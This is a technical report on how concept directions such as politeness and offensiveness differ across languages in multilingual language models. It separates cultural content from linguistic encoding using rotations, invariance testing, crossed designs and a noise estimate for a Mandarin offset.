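# Cultural Content and Linguistic Encoding in the Concept Directions of Multilingual Language Models

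## Concept directions in multilingual models

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model along which a concept, such as politeness or offensiveness, increases or decreases. Researchers use these vectors to detect a concept in text and to make a model express more or less of it. Early work dealt almost entirely with English. A multilingual model, which is trained on text in many languages, can have a separate direction for the same concept in each language. Researchers who compare these directions find them similar but not identical. The differences might reflect how speakers of each language understand the concept, or only how their language expresses it.

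### From text to a direction

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta). The list passes through a stack of layers, 32 in this model, and each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the list. The running total is called the residual stream, and its values at a particular layer are the activations at that layer. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) describes the prevailing account of what the layers do: the first layers assemble tokens into units such as a person's name, the middle layers process what those units mean, and the last layers pick the next word in the right language. Researchers therefore tend to look for concepts in the middle layers.

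A list of 4,096 numbers is also a position in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept people can name corresponds to a straight direction in that space, and the usual way to find the direction is to subtract one average from another. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, did this for seven value concepts in 16 languages, using models that are now several generations old. For harmfulness, they paired harmless requests with harmful ones (how to make a breakfast, how to make a bomb), took the activations at the last token of each text, and averaged the differences. Written out:

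v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation on texts that express the concept, and μ⁻ is the mean on texts that express its opposite. The method is called difference of means.

Subtraction removes whatever the two sets of texts have in common, such as language or subject matter, and keeps every difference between them, including those the researcher didn't want. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built directions for 1,036 concepts. They had a language model write both stories of each pair from the same setup, so that little besides the concept would differ. They also point out that a concept has no direction by itself, because a different opposite gives a different vector. Contrasting politeness with rudeness, for example, gives a different direction from contrasting it with casual speech, since a Japanese speaker can be casual with a friend without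 being rude.

### Reading a direction and using it

Probing means reading a concept from the activations. The simplest probe measures how far a text's activations point along the concept direction. Other probes use a linear classifier, which learns a weight for each number in the activations and adds up the weighted numbers to get a score. Steering means adding the concept vector v to the activations h while the model generates text, which gives h + αv, where α sets the strength. Schut and colleagues give the example of putting more love into a text by subtracting the activations for "hate" from those for "love" and adding the difference to the model's activations. If α is too large, the output becomes repetitive or nonsensical.

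Papers in this literature often report cosine similarity and AUROC. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, ignoring their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random vectors almost always have a cosine similarity close to 0. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

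A concept vector can sort new stories well even if its direction changes with the stories used to build it. When Scherbakov and colleagues built vectors from only eight stories on each side, the vectors sorted new stories with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93, but two vectors built from separate sets of eight had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 500 stories in each set, the cosine rose above 0.99. When comparing languages, this means that a probe can work in two languages whose directions differ, and that directions from small samples will differ even within one language.

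### What languages have in common

Schut and colleagues looked for a representation shared across languages in four models released in 2024. They chose 72 words, from "animal" and "taxi" to "thermodynamics", and collected ten sentences and ten unfinished prompts for each word in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They used the sentences to build a steering vector for each word in each language, then added these vectors while the models completed the prompts. They counted a completion as successful if it contained the target word and stayed coherent.

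Vectors for the same word in different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, or an angle of about 37 degrees. A further adjustment for the language of the sentences brought the vectors closer together, so the language itself accounted for part of the gap. English vectors generally steered the models best, even better than vectors made in the language the model was writing. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from every language would work about equally well if the models stored concepts in a fully shared form.

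They found the same bias toward English with the logit lens, a technique that converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the nearest word. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared at intermediate layers before the model produced the French ones. Articles and prepositions mostly did not appear in English first in that model.

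Other experiments suggest instead that models have concepts that belong to no particular language. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), a study of how models translate, cites work in which researchers changed the language and the concept independently of each other. Schut and colleagues think the two sets of experiments may have measured different things, because models had to produce a single word in the earlier ones and open-ended text in theirs. A model may well store a concept in a form shared across languages but not rely on that form when it writes.

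Later work found the advantage of English to be less general. Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, built vectors for positive and negative sentiment from word lists in English alone or pooled over 11 languages. In Google's Gemma-3, pooling raised the success rate from 54.7% to 60.7% in Basque and from 54.6% to 58.9% in Hausa. In Qwen3, a Chinese model, the English-only vectors did better on Chinese text, with a success rate of 53.4% against 48.0% for the pooled vectors.

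English is also not always the best source language. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, transferred vectors for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm between six languages. On average, the transferred vectors raised the share of outputs with the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4%. In Qwen3-8B, vectors from Bengali added 18.9 percentage points in other languages, while those from German added 6.7. Some of what the vectors encode therefore transfers, even for forms of expression that vary a good deal between languages. The effect may not be entirely due to figurative language, because the comparison texts were plain image captions, and Liu and colleagues warn that their vectors can also pick up genre and register.

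Little of this bears on culture. The concept of a taxi is much the same in Dutch and Mandarin, so a high cosine similarity between the two languages' directions for "taxi" is a poor guide to how similar their concepts of politeness are.

### Language and culture

Culture here means the norms, values and practices of a group of people, and it does not correspond exactly to language. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* that a doctor in Madrid, a patient in Buenos Aires and a health worker in rural Oaxaca can all ask a medical question in Spanish, though their clinical norms and health beliefs differ. A fairly uniform culture can also span several languages, and Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022) give the Nordic countries as an example in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*.

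The language a bilingual person is using can change which norms they apply. In *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives*, Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 2,065 bilingual Facebook users in India to do a task in either Hindi or English. Compared with a psychological incentive, money increased effort by 27% in Hindi and 52% in English. Participants were all from the same country and their language was assigned at random, so the difference was due to language.

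Hu, Casaponsa and colleagues (2025), in *Foreign cultural norms are better accepted in the second language*, found a similar pattern in 20 Chinese–English bilinguals living in Britain. In one test sentence, a woman who has just given birth is told she may take a bath either after a week, as is Chinese custom, or after a few hours, as is normal in Britain. Participants accepted endings that fitted British culture more readily in English than in Chinese, but accepted statements of general knowledge about equally in both languages.

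The language of a question seems to affect the cultural content of a language model's answer. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, put 20 advice questions with no cultural cues to five models in six languages, then translated all the answers into English. A language model used as a judge still matched most answers to the culture associated with the language of the question. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on that model's judgments and because translation can leave traces of the original wording.

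Fluency in a language does not guarantee that a model reflects local values. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) studied somewhat older models and found that better language ability correlated with closer cultural alignment in Google's Gemma family but not in OpenAI's models.

### Another norm or another grammar

If a politeness direction built from Japanese texts differs from one built from English texts, the model may have learned different norms of politeness or different grammar for expressing it.

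Grammar alone could make the politeness directions for Japanese and English differ. Japanese marks politeness on the verb. For example, *taberu* and *tabemasu* both mean "eat", but the second is the polite form. Most sentences in a collection of polite Japanese texts will end in such forms, so the difference of means captures the verb ending as well as the courtesy. English has no such ending, so the two directions would diverge even if Japanese and English readers agreed on which requests were polite. This would be an encoding difference, in which different activations represent the same judgment.

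The other plausible possibility is a content difference, in which the concept itself differs and people judge matched situations differently. Hershcovich and colleagues note that levels of formality in Japanese reflect the hierarchy of Japanese society, so politeness in Japanese may depend on rank in ways that politeness in English does not. The grammar and the norm may be hard to separate, since speakers observe the hierarchy partly through verb endings.

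Polish offers of help show how hard it can be to separate cultural content from linguistic encoding. An offer phrased as a command is acceptable in Polish but rude in English. Translating the words literally therefore changes the judgment, while turning the command into a question preserves both the intention and the judgment. Researchers cannot tell from the cosine between two directions which translation gives the right comparison.

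The distinction between cultural content and linguistic encoding matters to anyone who applies one probe or steering vector to all languages. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) found that probes for subject–verb agreement transferred less well between languages with more distant syntax, with a correlation of −0.66 over 272 ordered language pairs. The model, XGLM-1.7B, dates from 2021, but the result still shows that encoding alone can make a probe fail in another language, because subject–verb agreement is not a matter of cultural opinion.

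Steering can fail for technical reasons. Laurent and colleagues found that Javanese activations in Gemma-3 have a typical length of around 2,000, while the pooled sentiment vector has a length of around 5,000. At full strength, the vector overwhelms the Javanese activations and the text becomes incoherent.

A developer can repair faults like these by adding texts from more languages, changing a probe's alarm threshold, or shortening the vector. If the concept itself differs between communities, the same repairs may only make the system apply one community's standard to everyone more consistently. Translated test data will not expose this problem. Xu and colleagues machine-translated English datasets into 15 other languages and left cultural differences for later research, so their accuracy figures measure how well a model recovers judgments made about English text.

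Laurent and colleagues used word lists with a similar origin. The pleasantness scores are for the English words, and nobody adjusted them for speakers of Javanese or Hausa. The researchers describe the universality of their vectors as "mathematical rather than cultural" and name Javanese ideas of politeness among the things a pooled vector could override.

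## Telling a different concept from a different encoding

Given directions for many concepts in many languages, a researcher can write each one as a sum of three parts:

v(c,l) = s(c) + a(l) + r(c,l)

Here v(c,l) is the direction of concept c in language l, and the shared direction s(c) is the average of v(c,l) over all the languages. The offset a(l) is the average of v(c,l) − s(c) over all the concepts, so it is common to every concept in language l. The remainder r(c,l) is what is left of v(c,l) after subtracting s(c) and a(l), such as something specific to politeness in Korean. Together, a(l) and r(c,l) make up the language-specific part of the direction. Separating them requires more than one concept, and adding a language to the comparison changes s(c) and therefore a(l) and r(c,l).

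Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, split the activations for single words in much the same way. The model was NLLB-200, a translation system Meta released in 2022, and the words expressed 101 basic concepts, such as body parts and natural phenomena, in 135 languages. When the model read each word alone, the concept accounted for 44.7% of the variance and the language for 25.7%, leaving about 30% as a remainder. When Mathewson put the words into an English sentence, the language's share fell to 3.8%, but the remainder was still about 32%. Cultures presumably differ little in their concept of a knee, so a large remainder is not in itself evidence of cultural differences.

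A concept direction is the difference between the mean activations for two sets of texts, so anything the language adds equally to every text cancels out. If Korean adds the same vector m to the activations for every text, the difference between the polite mean p + m and the rude mean q + m is p − q. Scherbakov and colleagues saw the same cancellation when they put a description naming both the concept and its opposite in front of every story. The resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with those from the stories without it.

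The offset a(l) is therefore not a fixed marker of the language. It arises when the texts for a concept differ from those for its opposite in the same way across many concepts, for example because the positive texts in one language are always longer. It may also reflect culture. If speakers of a language associate politeness, respect and modesty with rank, all three directions shift the same way, and a(l) includes that shift. Subtracting a(l) to clean up the directions then removes a cultural difference.

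The remainder can reflect a cultural difference in one concept, but it also reflects wording, such as Japanese verb endings, and topic, if the rude stories in one language are set in offices and those in another in traffic. Some of it is sampling noise. Even with 128 stories on each side, Scherbakov and colleagues found a cosine of only 0.91 to 0.93 between two vectors for the same concept. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which deals with bias scores in different languages, uses "noise floor" for the difference a procedure produces when the language stays the same. Its literature review found no earlier study of such scores that reported a noise floor.

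Noise may also explain a result in *SteerEval* (2026), which tested steering on models that grade summaries. Vectors built for Russian and Turkish made grading in those languages worse, while a vector averaged over several languages improved it.

### One cosine, two explanations

The cosine between two directions does not explain the difference between them. Suppose, for example, that activations have only two dimensions. Axis 1 is the strength of an insulting word, and axis 2 is a breach of rank, such as a trainee addressing the company director by first name. The direction for offensiveness is (1, 0) in language A and (0.8, 0.6) in language B. Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, about the same as Schut and colleagues found for words like "taxi".

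One explanation is that B's speakers care about rank and A's do not. Matched situations then have the same activations in both languages. A strong insult between equals is at (1, 0), and a breach of rank without any insulting word is at (0, 1). The offensiveness score is the dot product of the activation and the language's direction, which is 0 in A and 0.6 in B for the breach of rank. This is a difference in content, and averaging the two directions would give the breach the wrong score in both languages.

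The other explanation is a difference in encoding, where B's activations are a copy of A's rotated by 37 degrees. The rotation moves a point (x, y) to (0.8x − 0.6y, 0.6x + 0.8y), so the insult moves to (0.8, 0.6) and the breach of rank to (−0.6, 0.8). The breach then scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 along B's direction, as in A.

| Situation | Score in A | Score in B if B's speakers weigh rank | Score in B if its activations are rotated |
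|---|---|---|---|
| Strong insult between equals | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Breach of rank, no insulting word | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Subtracting a(l) would not remove the rotation, because a(l) is a single offset per language and a rotation moves each concept's direction differently. Much of the rotation's effect therefore ends up in r(c,l), alongside any cultural content.

### Undoing the rotation

Neutral parallel sentences, on which nobody expects the two communities to disagree, can separate the two explanations. Suppose that sentences about train times vary along both axes. If B is a rotated copy of A, a sentence at (1, 2) in A is at (−0.4, 2.2) in B, and we can estimate the angle from enough such pairs. Rotating B's activations back by 37 degrees moves its offensiveness direction to (1, 0) and raises the cosine to 1. If B's speakers weigh rank instead, the neutral sentences are in the same places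 in both languages, so the estimated rotation is zero and the cosine stays at 0.8. Both explanations can also be partly right. If the estimated rotation is 20 degrees, correcting for it leaves 17 degrees to be explained and a cosine of about 0.96.

With thousands of dimensions, the usual method is orthogonal Procrustes analysis. The researcher subtracts each language's mean, stacks the activations for the parallel sentences as rows of two matrices, X for language B and Y for language A, and looks for the R that minimizes

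‖XR − Y‖, subject to RᵀR = I

The condition on R allows rotations and reflections but no stretching. The singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ gives the exact solution, R = UVᵀ.

In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) applied this method to eight open models, most of them from 2024. They fitted a shift and a rotation for each of seven languages on 750 factual claims with English counterparts, then had the models judge 750 other claims true or false. Average AUROC outside English rose from 0.823 to 0.859, compared with 0.870 in English. For Arabic in Llama-3B, it rose from 0.523, hardly better than guessing, to 0.841. The truth of a factual claim, such as one about a national border, does not depend on the language, so this improvement came from correcting a difference in encoding.

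The method can fail in several ways, one of which is that the sentence pairs may not cover the directions a concept depends on. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, 750 sentence pairs determine the rotation along at most 749 directions and leave it arbitrary along the others. This did little harm in the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, where at most 1.7% of a new claim's activation lay outside the directions covered. But the new claims came from the same 18 templates as the old ones, and most were about twin cities, borders and official languages. The concept of a breach of rank might depend heavily on directions that such sentences never use.

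The parallel sentences used to fit the rotation may also not be culturally neutral. If they include greetings or requests, the rotation can absorb part of the cultural difference the researcher wants to isolate.

The encoding difference may not be a rotation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that the usual training objective determines a model's representations only up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch as well as rotate. Undoing the best rotation would then leave a difference that looks like content. A more flexible map is not a simple fix, because it can fit chance features of the sample. When Ahmad and colleagues allowed the map to stretch, average AUROC fell to 0.786, below the 0.820 of the uncorrected models in the same comparison.

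Differences that remain after a successful correction still need explaining. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages. They fitted a rotation on 3,000 common English words, then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as whether "wedding dress" was nearer to red or white. Bilingual models differed from English-only models more than English-only models with different random starting values differed from one another. The second language had changed the English concepts, but Mukherjee and colleagues warn against attributing the change to culture. It could also come from which words occur together in the training texts, or from competition between meanings for the same parameters.

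### The same problem in questionnaires

Cross-cultural psychologists have long faced this problem with translated questionnaires. A higher average score on a depression scale may mean that people in one country are more depressed, or that one of the questions is easier to agree with in their language. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people with the same level of a trait give the same answers with the same probability, whichever group they belong to. *Position* (2025), a paper on giving human tests to AI systems, quotes the formal definition from Meredith (1993), which in slightly simplified notation is:

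F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

F is the distribution of the answers X, ξ is the trait and g is the group. Given a person's trait level, knowing their group does not improve the prediction of their answers.

Psychologists often assume that an answer equals τ + λ × trait + error, where λ is how steeply the answer rises with the trait and τ is the expected answer when the trait is zero. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* (Fischer and Karl, 2019) describes three levels of invariance. Configural invariance means that the same questions measure the trait in every group. Metric invariance also requires the same λ, so that one more point on the scale stands for the same increase in the trait. Scalar invariance requires the same τ as well, and researchers can compare the groups' averages only when it holds.

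Item bias is a failure of this kind in a single question. The bias is uniform if the question is harder or easier for one group by a constant amount, which preserves the order of people within the group. It is non-uniform if λ differs. Probes can have both kinds of bias. A probe that scores every Thai text half a point too high still ranks Thai texts correctly, so its AUROC on Thai texts does not change, but a threshold set on English texts will produce too many false alarms on Thai ones.

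Psychologists distinguish item bias from construct bias, in which the concept differs between groups. *Correction for measurement error in invariance testing* gives an example of construct bias from research on perceived control, where the belief that outside forces govern one's life has a negative connotation in individualistic cultures and a positive one in collectivistic cultures. Construct bias corresponds to a content difference, while item bias is closer to an encoding difference, although a question's cultural content can also cause item bias.

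Translated tests for language models contain a lot of item bias. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave translated arithmetic problems and exam questions to about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. To put the languages on one scale, they used the questions with the most stable difficulty as anchors, much as neutral sentences are used to estimate a rotation. After they adjusted for each language's overall difficulty, 48.3% of the arithmetic problems and 31.8% of the exam questions they tested were significantly harder or easier than in English. Arithmetic problems have the same answers in Swahili as in English, so researchers should expect many such shifts even without any difference in culture.

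Fischer and Karl advise researchers to trace a failure of invariance to its source, after which they may drop a question, a whole factor or one of the samples. They also consider it legitimate to conclude that the groups cannot be compared. In a study of culture, dropping the questions on which groups differ may remove the evidence of a cultural difference.

### Evidence from outside the geometry

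In the two-language example, speakers' judgments differed under one explanation and agreed under the other, so the most direct test is to collect local labels. Korean speakers can judge a set of Korean texts, and a researcher can then build one direction from their labels and another from labels carried over from English. Both directions use the same activations, so grammar and script cannot explain a difference between them. A poor translation still can, because raters may object to a clumsy phrase rather than the situation it describes. Raters from the same country also disagree with each other, so the gap between countries has to be larger than the gap between two groups from the same country to suggest a different concept.

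Another test keeps the language constant and varies the culture. If raters in Spain and Mexico disagree about the same Spanish sentences, grammar is not the cause, but vocabulary might be, since *coger* is an everyday verb for "take" in Spain and vulgar in Mexico. Finding no difference between the two countries in a model is also hard to interpret, because the model may have one direction for all Spanish text even if its users disagree.

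The reverse comparison uses several languages within one culture. If bilingual members of a community give the same judgments in both languages but the model's directions differ, the difference is in the encoding. If the judgments differ, the cause is less clear, because each language can bring different norms to mind, as may have happened with the Indian participants studied by Medvedev and colleagues.

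Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, varied language and cultural setting separately in a crossed design. They started from everyday questions, such as the age at which children start preschool, and wrote Q(i,j) for a set of questions about culture i in language j. For China and the United States this gives four sets:

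| | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| About the United States | Q(US, English) | Q(US, Chinese) |
| About China | Q(China, English) | Q(China, Chinese) |

Cells in the same row differ only in language, and cells in the same column differ only in culture. A study with just Q(US, English) and Q(China, Chinese) would change both at once.

The eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 or earlier. They generally did best on questions about the United States, even in other languages. However, on questions about China they scored 8.8 points higher on average in Chinese than in English, and on questions about Indonesia they scored 15.7 points higher in Indonesian. On questions about Iran, they scored about one point lower in Persian than in English. The effect of language thus depended on the culture, which only a crossed design can show.

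Ying and colleagues used one country per language, so their results cannot distinguish Spain from Mexico. Every pair of languages included English, so they could not directly compare Korean with Persian, for example. Some of the gaps may come from translation, since GPT-4o produced many of the new question sets and a translated list of accepted answers can miss local names.

A further test compares the directions with differences that researchers have measured independently in people. If the remainder reflects culture, languages whose speakers judge more differently should have directions that are further apart. Random noise would not produce this pattern, but grammar could, because neighboring cultures often speak related languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 pairs of monolingual models. The further apart two languages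 were in syntax, the less similar the models' representations were (a correlation of −0.64), and syntactic distance was the strongest of the predictors tested. A convincing comparison therefore needs languages that are similar in grammar but whose speakers judge differently, or the other way round. It also needs more than two languages, a point Fischer and Karl make about questionnaires.

The human measurements may also be flawed. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites an analysis by Sokolov which found that a widely used index of emancipative values lacks invariance across countries, except in its questions about pro-choice attitudes. Welzel, who created the index, disputes that strict invariance is necessary. If Sokolov is right, a model could match the index country by country without matching people's values.

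Collecting judgments from the models is no simpler. *GYROval* also cites a study of 56 models by Meyer and colleagues. In that study, response bias, such as a tendency to agree with any statement, accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance in the models' questionnaire answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. A model with a stronger bias toward "yes" in one language can appear to have different values in that language. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) deals with this by varying a question's construction separately from whether "yes" expresses approval or disapproval.

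In the last kind of test, causal intervention, a researcher changes the activations and observes the output. Zhou and colleagues fitted a rotation between an English model and a German one, then inserted rotated English activations into the German model while it completed a sentence about a capital city. In most cases the German model switched to the English model's answer. For offensiveness, a researcher could add the supposed rank component in language B and check whether the model judges breaches of rank more harshly but insults the same as before.

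An intervention can show that the model uses the information a probe has found. It needs a control because any large disturbance changes the output. In experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, random rotations lowered AUROC to 0.658. The added vector may also contain honorific grammar, not just the norm. A successful intervention shows only what the model uses, so researchers still need local judgments to know whether people in the community hold the norm.

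### Knowing a norm and applying it

A model that can state a norm when asked, for example that Korean students should not address a professor by first name, may still not follow it without a reminder when drafting a student's email. The questions in the study by Ying and colleagues name the country, and most concern everyday facts, so a model could score high on them and still write to every professor as an American student would.

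A model can also encode information that its answers do not express. Before the correction, Llama-3B's own verdicts on Arabic claims were close to chance, but a linear probe on its activations reached an AUROC of 0.871. Ahmad and colleagues split the average gap between English and the other languages into 0.026 from weaker information in the activations and 0.021 from the output stage making poorer use of it. There may be a further gap for norms, because a model can express a norm when asked and still follow a different one in its own writing.

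A Korean offensiveness direction that responds to breaches of rank is therefore evidence that the model represents rank, but not that it will warn a user whose email is too familiar. To test whether it will, a researcher could present the same email three times: with Korea named, with only Korean names and places as clues, and with no clue except the language. If the warning appears only when the prompt names Korea, the model can apply the norm but does not do so by default. A warning based on the language alone could also be wrong, since someone writing in Korean to a colleague in Toronto may want to follow Canadian norms.

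## How much of a direction depends on language

Scherbakov and colleagues built their 1,036 directions from stories in English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German, so their data show how much a direction changes with the language of the stories. They used Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They chose the concepts for their relevance to AI safety, including compassion, honor, familial duty and correct computer code.

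### Stories in five languages

Two larger language models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-v4-flash, wrote the stories. Each prompt specified a language, one of ten genres (such as diaries, memos or fables), and a contrast described in one or two sentences, such as admitting an error rather than hiding it. The model then invented ten setups and wrote two stories from each, one for each side of the contrast. Across ten genres and two models, this gives 200 stories per side in each language and 1,000 per side in all.

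The two stories from one setup share their characters and situation, but the generators created new setups for each language, so a Mandarin story about hiding an error is not a translation of an English one. This avoids the stiff wording of translated text, but the Mandarin and English directions can then differ because the stories are about different things.

Each concept had one description for all five languages, and the generators determined what counted as an example. The labels therefore apply the same definition in every language rather than a local one.

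### Leaving a language out

Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether a direction transfers by building it from four languages and using it to sort the stories in the fifth. They did the same with genres and generators. The ranges below span the three models' medians. The cosine compares the vector built from the remaining stories with one built only from the group left out.

| Group left out | Stories per side in that group | Median AUROC | Median cosine |
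|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 200 | 0.997–0.999 | 0.947–0.959 |
| One genre | 100 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.914–0.920 |
| One generator | 500 | 0.993–0.998 | 0.865–0.873 |

Building a vector from a language's own stories gave no advantage. When both vectors came from 150 stories per side, the median difference in AUROC was zero. The vectors also extend to languages absent from the stories. In Qwen3-8B, the cooperation vector promotes the Korean word *hamkke* ("together") and the Japanese *o-tagai* ("mutually").

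These AUROC values were unlikely to be low, because the generators wrote clear-cut examples. Even a classifier that only counted words and two-word phrases separated the two sides in English with a median AUROC of 0.986. The test has few borderline cases, on which Chinese and German readers might disagree. The result shows that the models recognize the contrast in the description whichever of the five languages a story is in.

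The bottom row of the table is a reason to interpret the cosines cautiously. Changing the generator moved the directions further than changing the language did, even though each generator supplied more stories than any one language. This larger shift reflects the writing styles of two language models, not a cultural difference between communities.

### The Mandarin offset

Scherbakov and colleagues also subtracted the activations for individual stories from those for their counterparts and checked whether they could identify the language from the difference vectors. In Qwen3-8B at layer 18, the median AUROC for telling Mandarin from the other four languages was 0.942, and the AUROC was above 0.9 for 850 of the 1,036 concept pairs. At similar depths, the median was 0.979 in Llama and 0.990 in Gemma.

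Subtracting one story's activations from the other's removes anything the language adds equally to both, but not the effect of the words that mark the contrast. In English, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of those about hiding it. The English difference vectors therefore contain some of the activation for "sorry", and the Mandarin ones contain some of the activation for a Mandarin apology.

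The separation already appears at the embedding layer, with a median AUROC of at least 0.97. At this layer, the model has not yet taken any context into account, so each token has a fixed vector. Mandarin shares very few tokens with the other four languages, so the difference vectors would separate here even if every story were an exact translation. This points to encoding but does not rule out culture, because a story's topic also affects which tokens it contains.

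Script is probably not the only reason that Mandarin stands out, since Russian has its own alphabet too. Mandarin is also the only one of the five languages outside the Indo-European family. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors representing 19 languages clustered by family, grammatical type and script, as one would expect if such differences were mostly linguistic. But China is arguably also the cultural outlier among the places where these five languages are spoken, so a sample like this cannot separate the linguistic explanation from the cultural one.

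For each concept, the Mandarin offset is the mean difference vector in Mandarin minus the mean in the other four languages. It combines the effect of Mandarin on all concepts with its effect on that particular concept. Scherbakov and colleagues report that the offset is 9 to 12% as long as the full concept vector. The offsets' largest shared component explains 18 to 25% of their variation.

A component common to compassion and correct code is more likely to come from the way Mandarin text is written than from a Chinese understanding of each concept. Part of it may arise because the contrast between good and bad is sharper or weaker in the Mandarin stories than in the others. The average of all the concept vectors roughly follows this contrast, and the shared component's cosine with that average is about 0.33 in absolute value. However, this overlap accounts for only about 11% of the component's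 squared length.

### How much of the offset is noise

Scherbakov and colleagues do not report the offset length expected by chance. The following estimate is this report's own, based on how well their vectors agree when built from separate halves of the stories.

Let the true concept vector have length 1, and let the sampling error from n matched story pairs have an average squared length of k/n. In thousands of dimensions, independent errors are nearly at right angles to each other and to the vector. Two vectors built from separate sets of n pairs then have a cosine of about

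1 / (1 + k/n)

With 500 pairs in each set, the median cosine was 0.994 to 0.995, so k is between 2.5 and 3.0. Sets of 250 pairs, with a cosine of 0.988 to 0.990, give the same range. The Mandarin mean comes from 200 pairs and the mean for the other languages from 800, so the expected squared length of the error in the offset is

k/200 + k/800 = k/160

Chance alone would produce an offset whose squared length is 0.016 to 0.019 times that of the vector. The offset would then be about 13% as long as the vector, slightly more than the 9 to 12% that Scherbakov and colleagues report.

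Taken at face value, then, the offset is no larger than noise would make it, which is hard to reconcile with the cosines in the table. Noise alone would give a cosine of about 0.99 between one language's vector and the vector from the other four, but the median was around 0.95. A cosine of 0.947 to 0.959 implies a perpendicular difference of 30 to 34% of the vector's length. Mandarin is unlikely to be much closer to the other languages than the typical language is.

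The figures would be consistent if the 9 to 12% referred to squared length. The offset would then be 30 to 35% as long as the vector, and noise would account for 13 to 21% of its squared length. This reading seems more plausible, but only a recalculation from the stories can confirm it.

The estimate assumes that Mandarin stories vary about as much as the others. It may also be too low, because a generator wrote the ten setups for each combination of concept, genre and language in one response. If those setups resemble each other, the two halves of the data are less independent than they appear.

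Noise could contribute to the shared component, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, so sampling errors for different concepts will tend to line up. Scherbakov and colleagues found that the offsets of two concepts have an average absolute cosine 10 to 15 times that of random directions. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions average only about 0.012, so the figure for the offsets is still low, at roughly 0.12 to 0.19. A better baseline would be the offset of 200 story pairs drawn equally from all five languages, compared with the offset of the remaining 800.

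### What the rest may contain

If the 9 to 12% is a share of squared length, and the shared component contains little noise, 50 to 70% of the Mandarin offset is still unexplained. Wording specific to each concept could account for much of this. For ten concept pairs, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 60 most distinctive English words with neutral nouns such as "place" and "thing". Eight of the ten vectors then had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, and the one for utilitarian reasoning fell to 0.78. Replacing 60 other words left the cosine at 0.98 or above. Replacing a few dozen words in one language can therefore change a vector's direction almost as much as a typical change of language does.

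The directions might also differ because the stories have different subjects. If the Mandarin stories about familial duty were mostly about aging parents and the German ones about inheritance, the directions would differ even if readers in both countries agreed about every story. The choice of subjects might itself reflect culture, but it would be the culture as the generators represent it.

Researchers could use the concept list to look for cultural content. It includes 15 pairs about code and debugging, for which cultural differences should be small, and six about honor, shame and face. Larger Mandarin offsets for the second group would suggest cultural content. The comparison should account for noise in each concept separately, because all six honor pairs are among the third of concepts whose vectors need the most stories to stabilize. Scherbakov and colleagues have released the stories,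 so other researchers could run this test. A positive result would still need local labels, since it could reflect how two Chinese companies' models write about honor in Mandarin.

### Figurative language in six languages

Liu and colleagues compared the shared and language-specific parts of a direction by steering with each. For each language and figure of speech, they averaged the vectors from the other languages. They then removed the component along this average from the language's own vector, leaving a residual at right angles to the average. They steered with the original vector, the average and the residual at the same strength. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-8B's outputs that contained the intended figure of speech, averaged over the figures available in each language.

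| Language of the output | No steering | Own vector | Mean of other languages | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2 | 21.9 | 29.8 | 8.6 |
| Chinese | 14.7 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 24.2 |
| Bengali | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Spanish | 5.4 | 12.9 | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Italian | 7.6 | 23.2 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| German | 7.8 | 20.2 | 27.7 | 11.4 |

Across four models, the mean of the other languages' vectors did at least as well as a language's own vector in 15 of 24 model-language combinations. The residual did worse than the language's own vector in all 24. Most of what helps a model write figuratively in one language can therefore be obtained from the other languages' vectors.

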